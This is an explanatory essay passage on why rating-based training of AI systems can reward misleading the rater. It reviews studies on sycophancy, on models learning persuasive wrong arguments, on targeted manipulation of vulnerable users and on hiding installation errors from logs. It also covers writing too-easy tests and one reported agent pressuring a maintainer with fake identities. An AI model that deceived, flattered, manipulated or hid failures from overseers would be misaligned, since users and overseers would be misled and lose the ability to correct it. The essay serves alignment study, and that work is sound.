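As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, they scored lower than the human ideas on all four, though none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The study therefore leaves open whether the human ideas were better, but anyone relying on the early ratings would have wrongly expected a clear AI lead after execution.

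The early ratings were also poor predictors of how individual ideas would score after execution. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. There were too few ideas to rule out a moderate positive relationship.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Many who read the proposals assumed the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict, but that the paper would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see the results. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Some problems could have been found in the proposals, such as one AI idea's reliance on a dataset that doesn't exist.

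The second group of reviewers may have applied a stricter standard because they were judging finished papers. This could explain why the human ideas' overall scores fell by 0.63, but it doesn't easily explain why the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.98. Six AI ideas also lost an attractive feature when the researchers replaced a proposed human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. The optimizer's curse is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers were assigned ideas at random and didn't pick the highest-rated ones. A developer who picks the highest-rated ideas should expect an even larger fall.

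### Approving an agent's plan before it acts

An AI agent can show its plan to the user before acting on it, which makes the user the rater. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed.

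Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent reached it, some could do both and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, but nobody voted to approve or reject a whole plan.

Most people who couldn't edit the plans trusted them, whether the plans were correct or flawed. Only 3% to 21% distrusted the flawed plans, depending on the plan and the group, while 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones. The clearest mistake was on the currency task, which required two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it missed one of the transactions. The task failed for everyone who couldn't edit the plan, yet 80% to 89% of them had trusted it.

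Trusting the other flawed plans was less of a mistake than it sounds. With the imperfect credit card plan, the agent still got the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. In contrast, the plan for a trip to Japan, which He and colleagues classed as correct, succeeded in only 6% of automatic runs because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose to 23% when people could check each action, since they could then see the wrong itinerary, which they couldn't have found by reading the plan.

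Editing raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but it lowered the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing also didn't make people's trust more accurate. Participants risked no real money and earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan, so someone paying a real bill might read more carefully.

### Rubrics drawn from finished research

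If raters struggle to predict how research will turn out, developers can use completed research as a guide. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train language models to write research plans. One language model turned each published paper into a research goal and a list of features that a good plan should have. A second model narrowed each list to ten items.

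A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was trained to write a plan from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the rubric. A rubric item counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward was the share of items met, minus 1 if the plan broke the format rules. These rules included a 750-word limit because early versions of the training had made the plans much longer.

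One goal was to design a method that automatically improves the instructions language models read before using software tools. One item in its rubric required the method to decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions. This requirement wasn't stated in the goal, and a rater who hadn't read the paper might never have thought of it.

Goel and colleagues had 25 machine learning experts compare a system's plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained system's plan in 70% of these judgments and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original system's. In 73.4% of judgments, they expected the trained system's plan to lead to better research results, but they considered it more feasible in only 36.4% and clearer to carry out in only 43.7%.

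Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% is a forecast. Si and colleagues' reviewers made similar forecasts from proposals, and these were poor predictions. Goel and colleagues' experts may have had an easier job because they were comparing two plans for the same goal, although that advantage didn't help the users in Balepur and colleagues' study much.

Training against the rubrics also showed the usual signs of over-optimisation. After about 120 steps, the system's self-graded score kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail. The system's self-grades for cost efficiency improved throughout training, while the stronger model's grades for it fell. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results.

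This kind of training prevents some failures of foresight. The grader doesn't have to work out from scratch what a good study needs, and the system can learn to plan medical research without anyone testing its bad plans on patients. For medical goals, a panel of models scored the trained system's plans higher on the rubrics, but no medical experts took part.

A rubric score doesn't show whether a new plan would work. The rubric comes from one published study, so it may say little about approaches that failed, and it may undervalue a good plan that takes a different route. In a side experiment with a smaller model, the trained system's plans met 29.7% of rubric items, while summaries of the methods in the published papers met 24.1%. Goel and colleagues attribute the summaries' lower score to vagueness and missing important details. An untested plan can still outscore a summary of completed,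 published research if the plan spells out more of the details.

### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Agents often act one step at a time, so an overseer can judge each step separately. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding each step according to the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, regardless of what happens afterwards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because training optimizes each step only for its own reward, while the overseer considers later consequences.

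Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for the rewards that follow it. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the two methods compare like this:

- Ordinary credit for step t: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …
- MONA's credit for step t: rₜ + the overseer's forecast for step t

Here rₜ is any immediate reward at step t. With ordinary credit, a system can learn a step that the overseer would not have approved, as long as it leads to high rewards later. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward if the program passes. Ordinary training can teach it to write tests that are too easy. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends on what the overseer thinks of them, so the model earns nothing extra for making the later step easier.

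For example, a system planning a cancer trial might first choose a measure of success and then treatments, with a final reward that depends on the reported success rate. If a lenient measure leads to a final reward of 10 and a strict one to 5, ordinary training favours the lenient measure. MONA favours the strict measure if the overseer forecasts a usefulness of 8 for it and 3 for the lenient one.

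That works only because the overseer recognised the lenient measure as a bad choice. If it looked reasonable and the overseer gave it a 9, MONA would train the system to choose it. MONA blocks tricks that earn reward only after several steps, but a single step that fools the overseer is still rewarded. The overseer must also give the forecast without looking at the later results, or those results will affect the reward.

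MONA can also prevent a system from learning good steps that the overseer doesn't appreciate. In the basketball problem, most users preferred the plan that worked with totals. If they had been the overseers, they would have rewarded its opening step and taught the system the less helpful method. The wrong answers that followed would not have corrected this, because MONA is designed to keep later results from changing the reward for earlier steps.

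### Waiting for the outcome

Outcome reward doesn't require anyone to predict how well a plan will work, because it uses what happened when somebody carried the plan out. This is cheap for short tasks with known answers. Balepur and colleagues' whole user study cost $4,000, or less than a dollar per execution, partly because some participants received course credit instead of money.

Research is much more expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an idea that took 103 hours. Reviews added about $210 per idea, and computing was extra. Goel and colleagues trained on 6,872 machine learning goals and generated eight plans at a time for each, or about 55,000 plans in one pass through the goals. Carrying them all out at Si and colleagues' prices would cost about $158 million and take 5.7 million hours. AI agents could lower the cost of experiments that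 run entirely on a computer, but not of those that need patients.

The delay also limits a developer to two rounds of feedback in a decade if each plan takes five years to produce a result. A single result is also partly luck, since a plan that works 60% of the time will fail on 40% of first attempts. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past research to predict how new ideas would turn out, then using its predictions as the reward. This would be much faster, but it would again depend on foresight, now the model's, and training would again push the system towards whatever the model overrated.

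Outcome reward also covers only the outcomes that somebody measures. If the reward in the Parkinson's disease example depends on finding a cure, the plan with the robotic laboratories could receive the full reward. The designers could add a penalty for damage to the biosphere, but only if they anticipated it. Even then, the system would receive the penalty only after the damage was done.

A system that learns from outcomes can find out that a plan is bad only after someone carries it out. Goel and colleagues point out that plans are especially likely to be flawed early in training, so trial and error in fields such as medicine raises ethical problems and wastes resources. Rare disasters are even harder to learn from. If a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each time it is used, there is about a 90% chance that 100 trials will pass without one. In that case, outcome reward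 will have taught the system to keep using the plan. Testing the plan in a simulation would be safer, but the simulation could reveal the danger only if its builders had known enough to include it.

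## How a capable system can win ratings by misleading the rater

A rater who judges a plan before anyone carries it out gets much of their information about it from the system that wrote it. The system can therefore manipulate the rater, which here means raising its rating by changing what the rater believes or feels without improving the work.

Writers on the subject often use "deception" for several things that need different abilities. These five are worth keeping apart:

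- An honest mistake that the rater misses. A plan for a cancer trial gives a dose in milligrams that should be in micrograms, and the rater reads past it.
- Flattery. The rater has mentioned a favourite theory of how tumours spread, and the system builds its plan around that theory because raters like to see their views confirmed.
- A persuasive but wrong argument, learned without any intent to mislead. Plans that quoted a statistic earned higher ratings during training, so the system now puts a statistic in every plan, whether or not it has one.
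- Deliberate deception. The system has information that the drug failed in mice and leaves it out because the rater would mark the plan down.
- Coercion. The system threatens to publish the rater's private messages unless its lighthouse story gets a 10. The rater knows that the story is bad and gives it the 10 anyway.

A rater far cleverer than the system can still miss an honest mistake late in the day, such as a wrong unit, or enjoy being agreed with. To persuade the rater of a wrong argument, the system needs an advantage only on the point at issue, and the rater's lack of time or information can give it one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand fooled raters far more intelligent than it was. The hand had learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object.

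To deceive a rater deliberately, a system has to keep track of what the rater knows. This doesn't take superhuman ability, since young children lie to their parents, but deceiving a careful rater repeatedly is much harder. Coercion depends mostly on leverage. A system that can only return a story has little to threaten anyone with, while one that can read the rater's email might have plenty, even if the rater is more intelligent. MIRI's version of Taylor's talk presents both manipulation and coercion as things a system much smarter than a human may be able to do. Flattery and persuasive errors become a problem well below that level of intelligence.

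### The argument for expecting manipulation

The general argument has three premises:

1. A system can raise its rating without improving its work.
2. Doing so is sometimes easier than improving the work.
3. The reward depends only on the rating, so training reinforces both ways of raising it.

If all three hold, training will sometimes teach a system to manipulate its raters instead of doing better work. This can happen even if the system has no intention of misleading anyone.

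There is good evidence that ratings can rise without the work getting better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research on flattery, usually called sycophancy. In human preference data from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. Later studies found language models that complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and models that took either side of a moral conflict depending on whose account they heard. Some reward models don't have this fault, including the two that Wang and colleagues tested.

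Whether manipulation is easier than honest improvement depends partly on what the system already does. Training can only reinforce outputs that the system produces. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the initial push towards a habit is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × g

where p is how often the system already shows the habit and g is how much the habit adds to the rating. Say a system opens 20% of its stories with a compliment to the reader, which adds half a point, while 1% of its stories have a well-constructed plot, which adds two points. The push is 0.08 towards compliments and about 0.02 towards better plots. Training would therefore strengthen the compliments about four times as fast at first, although a good plot is worth four times as much. These numbers are invented, but most language models have read a great deal of flattery and can produce it on demand.

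Training reinforces both ways of raising the rating only while the rater fails to notice the manipulation. If raters spot compliments and deduct points for them, compliments become less common. But raters mostly spot clumsy manipulation. Even if they deducted points for open praise, the system would still be rewarded for quietly adopting the rater's favourite theory, because that looks like agreement between two well-informed parties.

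### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues analysed mathematically what happens when a rater sees only part of a system's behaviour. The rater forms a belief about the rest and rates the behaviour by its average value under that belief. In the earlier notation, U is how good the behaviour really was and B is how good it looks to the rater. The overestimation error is B − U and the underestimation error is U − B, with each set to zero when the difference is negative.

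They then compare the system that would get the highest ratings with the system that would truly do best, and define two ways for the highest-rated one to go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation means that it causes more overestimation on average than the truly best system, and looks at least as good.
- Overjustification means that it causes less underestimation on average than the truly best system, but does worse in reality.

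Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, gives childhood examples of both in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play can sweep the dirt under the furniture, which is deceptive inflation. He can also keep carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working. This is overjustification, because the detour slows the cleaning and his parents are trying to watch television.

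The main theorem is that if the highest-rated system isn't truly the best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. On average, B minus U equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The highest-rated system has an average B at least as high as the truly best system's and a lower average U, so its average B minus U is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error than the truly best system, a lower underestimation error, or both.

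In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs a driver on a user's computer, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install a larger program that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The rater sees only a log of messages, and the assistant can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Hiding a failure loses the user one more point because nobody knows to fix it.

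After a hidden failure, the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had stopped after the driver. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log conceals a failure, they value it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. With a 50% chance that the installation works, the three strategies compare like this:

| Strategy | True value | Value to the rater |
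|---|---|---|
| Try to install and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install and hide any errors | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the assistant's performance by 2.4 points on average. Logging errors openly would look better only if the rater were more than 83% sure that the log concealed a failure.

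Making raters more suspicious can create the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only 20% of the time. Stopping after the driver is now actually best, at 1 point, while an open attempt averages −1. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4, hiding errors at about −1.3 and an open attempt at −1. The open attempt gets the highest rating, so training teaches the assistant to try an installation that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification. In this version of the example, no level of suspicion makes stopping the highest-rated choice, because hiding errors gives the same log as stopping when the installation fails and a much better one when it works.

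The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, points out that a system that overjustifies may be easier to supervise because it makes an extra effort to show what it is doing, even if it wastes some of the user's time. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant prints a long report that the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation worked.

The theorem describes a system that fully maximises its ratings after unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't predict how far ordinary training goes in this direction. It also doesn't distinguish deliberate deception from habits learned without intent. Emmons says on AXRP that what the system is thinking was deliberately left out of the definition, which assumes only trial and error.

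A partial view doesn't cause the problem by itself. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, the average rating would equal the true average. In the installation example, a rater who knew that the assistant always tries to install the program and hides its failures would recognise every short log as a failure. Real raters have to guess how the system behaves, which also makes it hard to correct their ratings by modelling their beliefs.

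### An experiment with hurried raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could check the raters. In one, a language model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

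The reading model's reward came from one of two reward models. One was trained on earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and the other, more general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues used easy tests to imitate people in a pilot study, who had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

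People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes per item and could look at the passage. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on reading, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 on programming. Raters also approved more of the outputs that were wrong:

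| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract writes two of these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved 50% to 62% more of the wrong outputs than before. They were trying just as hard, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

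Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly. In one case it argued for one answer at first and for the other by the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

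As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. They also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with ratings. This fits the idea that those models had learned persuasive habits without intent to deceive, though the detector could have failed for other reasons.

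### Criticism of the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it classified about 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened versions. The code also left the passage out of the reward model's input entirely.

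A model in that position can usually only guess the answer, and the reward model cannot check the guess against the text, so the main thing training can improve is how convincing the argument sounds. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training with full passages for both models, a newer language model, and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. To test the effect of the missing text, they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. The model then learned little, but it didn't repeat the original pattern of accuracy falling as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, while the decline in accuracy also depended on the older model or some other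 detail.

Wen and colleagues defend their choices in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The comparison is only partly convincing, because someone who skims an article for three minutes will still catch some false claims, while a reward model without the article has nothing to check them against.

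People did approve more wrong outputs from the trained models, and the critique doesn't overturn that result. It weakens the claim that ordinary training would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and used no human raters. On the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

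The rerun also doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more persuasive. Suppose raters had approved wrong answers at the same rates as in the original study, 41% before the corrected training and 65% after. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would have fallen from about 21% to 18%. Users would be slightly better off overall, but less likely to notice when an answer was wrong.

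For the general argument, the rerun mainly bears on whether misleading people is easier than doing better work. The model could earn more reward by learning to answer correctly when it could read the passage, but without the passage it could do little except make its argument sound better. A developer who trains a system on tasks it can't do, or gives it too little information to do them, therefore creates the conditions in which persuasion is rewarded most.

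### When users supply the ratings

Chandna and colleagues say that training on human feedback has already created an incentive to mislead in commercial systems, though the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators. In one well-known failure, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, the model had become flattering "to the point of unreliability".

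A system is more likely to win ratings by misleading users than by misleading annotators. Annotators read answers to other people's questions, often with instructions to check them, while users rate answers about their own lives, usually without checking anything. Users may also be lonely, ill or keen to hear that a bad decision was a good one, and the system learns a lot about them from the conversation before they give a rating.

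*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Additional safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

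Average ratings would hardly reveal this kind of targeting. If manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating from 6 to 10 and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by only 0.08 points. A developer who tests the system with 50 ordinary users might see nothing wrong. The study's main limitation is that language models played the users, and the researchers decided how those users would respond to manipulation. The study shows that a system can learn to find and exploit a vulnerable minority if one exists, but not how many real users would reward manipulation.

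### How persuasive current systems are

To manipulate human raters, a system must also be able to change people's minds, and current systems are very good at this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

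Raters differ from potential donors in that their job is to find faults, they can often compare two outputs, and a developer can give them training and more time. A system that is good at raising money won't necessarily be as good at getting a flawed cancer plan past an oncologist. The result also concerns what systems can do when asked to persuade, and doesn't show whether training on ratings makes them persuade when asked to write a good plan.

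The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent operating outside training had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. The maintainer, who was not a training rater, refused.

### From training experiments to systems more capable than people

The evidence that training on feedback can cause harm is strongest for flattery, which has affected a widely used product. For persuasive wrong arguments, the best direct test with human raters used small models and a disputed training setup. There is also evidence of deliberate deception, but it is unclear whether training on human ratings caused it. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for its o1 model, which describes cases where the model knowingly gave false information or left out something important. None of these studies shows a system coercing the people who rate it during training, so that part of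 the argument is extrapolation.

A more capable system is better at earning high ratings honestly, as the rerun with full passages suggests, but also better at earning them by misleading the rater. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of the system's work the rater can follow.

A rater may be able to recognise improvements in a cancer plan up to a quality of 7 but be unable to tell a 7 from a 9. Better science and better presentation both raise the rating up to that point, but after it only better presentation does. A system that can already write plans of quality 7 would therefore gain no rating points by improving the science, and would lose points if the extra science made the plan harder to follow. The corrected reading experiment stayed below this kind of limit because the reward model had access to the text containing the answers. Its reassuring result may not carry over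 to work that the rater can't check.

Raters can raise the limit by learning, consulting specialists or waiting for results. Persuasion may also have a limit, since more polish might add little to a plan that is already clear and confident, and raters who discover they were misled may become harder to convince.

The models in these experiments acquired misleading habits by trial and error, so the habits appeared in their outputs during training, where a careful developer had some chance of noticing them. A system that could predict its raters' reactions might work out a new way to mislead them before trying it, in which case earlier tests of its behaviour would contain no examples of it.

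## Whether judging work is easier than doing it

Training on ratings assumes that people can recognise good work they couldn't have produced themselves. Most readers who enjoy a novel couldn't have written it, and a patient can tell that a treatment worked without knowing how to design one. People usually summarise this idea as "evaluation (or verification) is easier than generation". In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example that confirming a possible bug in a large program, once somebody has pointed it out, is much easier than finding it.

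The slogan can mean at least three things:

- Checking a solution: a person who receives a finished solution or proof can tell whether it is correct.
- Comparing outputs: a person who sees two outputs can tell which is better.
- Ruling out serious flaws: a person who has examined an output can be sure that nothing is badly wrong with it.

For some tasks, checking that a solution is correct also rules out serious flaws. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle can take a long time, but checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes, because a grid without repeats can't be wrong in any other way.

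Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. But a visitor can't tell from seeing the photos load whether the site leaks passwords. Similarly, in Leike's example, a programmer could confirm and fix 50 reported bugs, and be fairly confident that the new version was better than the old one, without knowing whether another bug remained.

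The difficulty of checking work also depends on what comes with it. A commenter on John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of semiprimes, which are numbers made by multiplying two primes. Making a large one is easy. Confirming that someone else's large number is a semiprime is very hard, because it means finding the factors, but it becomes easy if they provide the two primes. Similarly, it is hard for a rater to confirm that a story is plagiarised until someone names the source.

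Which version of the claim that judging work is easier than doing it matters depends on the job. Comparisons are mostly enough for training a system to write short stories, since a story with an unnoticed flaw does little harm. But a hospital needs to rule out fatal flaws in a cancer plan before carrying it out.

### The 2022 argument about AI-written proposals

Leike proposed in 2022 that developers build an AI system good enough to help with alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. People would judge the system's proposals instead of inventing them all. A commenter on the forum page for his post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that rewarding proposals for looking promising also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. The commenter argued that evaluation isn't easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main problem.

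Paul Christiano agreed with part of this. He thought fooling the rater is obviously easier than doing good work in a short evaluation. But he expected doing good work to become easier quite quickly in a long evaluation where equally well-informed critics point out flaws, though he added that this depends on the kind of work.

His opponents answered by comparing how many proposals would look good with how many would work. One commenter supposed that 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer and that 2¹⁰⁰ of these would work, so a promising text picked at random would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of working. Longer evaluation would help, but perhaps not enough. The commenter guessed that 2³⁰⁰ texts might pass a quick rating during training, and that 2¹⁵⁰ might still persuade Christiano after he had thought about them for five years. Even then, only about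 one persuasive text in a quadrillion would work.

Christiano replied that the same count applies to proposals written by people. Most texts that a human author could use to persuade a reviewer are also wrong, yet people trying to do good research don't usually end up with persuasive nonsense. He also objected that the argument gives almost no weight to how good the reviewer is. He suggested imagining the work delegated to skilled people with no conscience.

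This reply answers the numerical argument well, since neither people nor machines write by picking at random from all persuasive texts. But it makes the writer's motives and methods matter more. Others in the discussion noted that human researchers can observe their own thinking and have some reason to trust it. Their proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them from a huge range for their ability to pass review. When an AI system writes the proposal, the reviewer may have little evidence beyond the text.

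Leike thought it unlikely that people could reliably reject bad proposals. He noted that wrongly rejecting good ones matters much less. If reviewers reject 99 of every 100 good proposals, the developer can get more proposals, but a single bad one that gets through could be disastrous. He was optimistic about a weaker claim, that people are better at judging proposals than at writing them when they have the same AI assistance for both.

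Part of the dispute comes from using "recognise" for different tasks. One participant said that recognising a good encryption method, or a successful attack on one, is clearly easier than inventing it. A critic guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning how to recognise a good method, and pointed out that nobody has proved AES secure. Both can be right, because confirming that one attack works is much easier than ruling out every possible attack.

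### Wentworth's case against easy verification

Wentworth thinks much of the slogan's appeal comes from a branch of computer science where researchers study a class of problems called NP. These are, roughly, problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers believe that some of them are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth argues that NP problems are easy to check by definition, so they provide little evidence about whether work in general is easier to judge than to do.

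He gives a case where judging the work is harder than doing it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. One commenter replied that a customer could ask for a program that obviously stops and send back anything unclear. Wentworth answered that this doesn't help against an adversary, who would look for a program that seems obviously fine to the customer but isn't.

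They also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

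An invented example shows how each of them is partly right. Suppose 20% of a system's plans have a fatal flaw, and a rater approves every sound plan and catches 90% of the flawed ones. About 2.4% of the approved plans are then flawed, which is a great improvement on 20% but still far too high for plans that could kill thousands of people. If training also teaches the system to hide the flaws in its plans, so that the rater catches only half of the flawed ones, the figure rises to 11%.

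In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary shopping. He expects that thorough research into any of the products in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, would usually reveal a flaw that he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers can't see. He expects alignment research delegated to AI systems to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

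He thinks formal checks don't avoid this problem. If he pays a contractor to write part of an app, software can in principle prove that the code does what he wants. But he would first have to state what he wants in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the code.

A commenter on the post had the opposite experience with popular products, mostly discovering clever features they hadn't known about. The commenter also pointed out that a buyer has limited time and only needs to end up better off. That seems right for refrigerators, since one with a badly designed shelf still keeps food cold, and the owner can return one that doesn't cool properly. Delegation therefore works well enough despite possible hidden flaws, but only where the flaws are small or show up in time to act on them. Wentworth gives almost no chance to Christiano being right about verification, but a significant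 chance to AI systems successfully doing most alignment work.

### What would tell the two views apart

Wentworth argues that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they can't recognise, even if such flaws were common, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggests looking at jury trials, where lawyers point out the errors in each other's arguments and juries are still notoriously unreliable. Another commenter replied that juries might go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions from the court.

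The commenter who had defended delegation proposed looking at fields where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, a person who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows their explanation. The commenter had also looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. This supports the idea that reported flaws are easy to check, but it doesn't show that anyone would have found them unaided.

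Experiments on AI systems have mostly tested short evaluations. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, but they had only three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, so the result fits both Christiano's view and Wentworth's. The experts who searched for plagiarism, often for more than an hour, found sources that earlier raters had missed. However, the systems they examined hadn't been trained to get past such a search.

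A better test would train copies of one system on difficult questions with known answers, giving raters ten minutes per answer for one copy, ten hours for another and 100 hours for a third. If Christiano is right, the share of approved answers that are wrong should fall quickly as raters get more time, while if Wentworth is right, it should level off at a rate still too high for approved answers to be trusted. A thousand 100-hour ratings at $20 an hour would cost $2 million. The test would also leave out the most important cases, where nobody knows the answer.

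### Research that people judge badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nearly everyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though few could write down exactly how they know. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks "for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

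They imagine AI systems helping to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to use. Nobody can find out by letting it loose where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to test it in safer settings and judge how much the results mean. The final product is an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument then runs as follows:

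1. Making this estimate involves fuzzy tasks that people judge badly.
2. Training on human approval therefore teaches AI researchers to make the mistakes that people miss.
3. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, the mistake may come to light only after somebody has put a dangerous system to use.
4. The research could therefore look convincing and still be catastrophically wrong, even if the AI systems doing it have no wish to mislead anyone.

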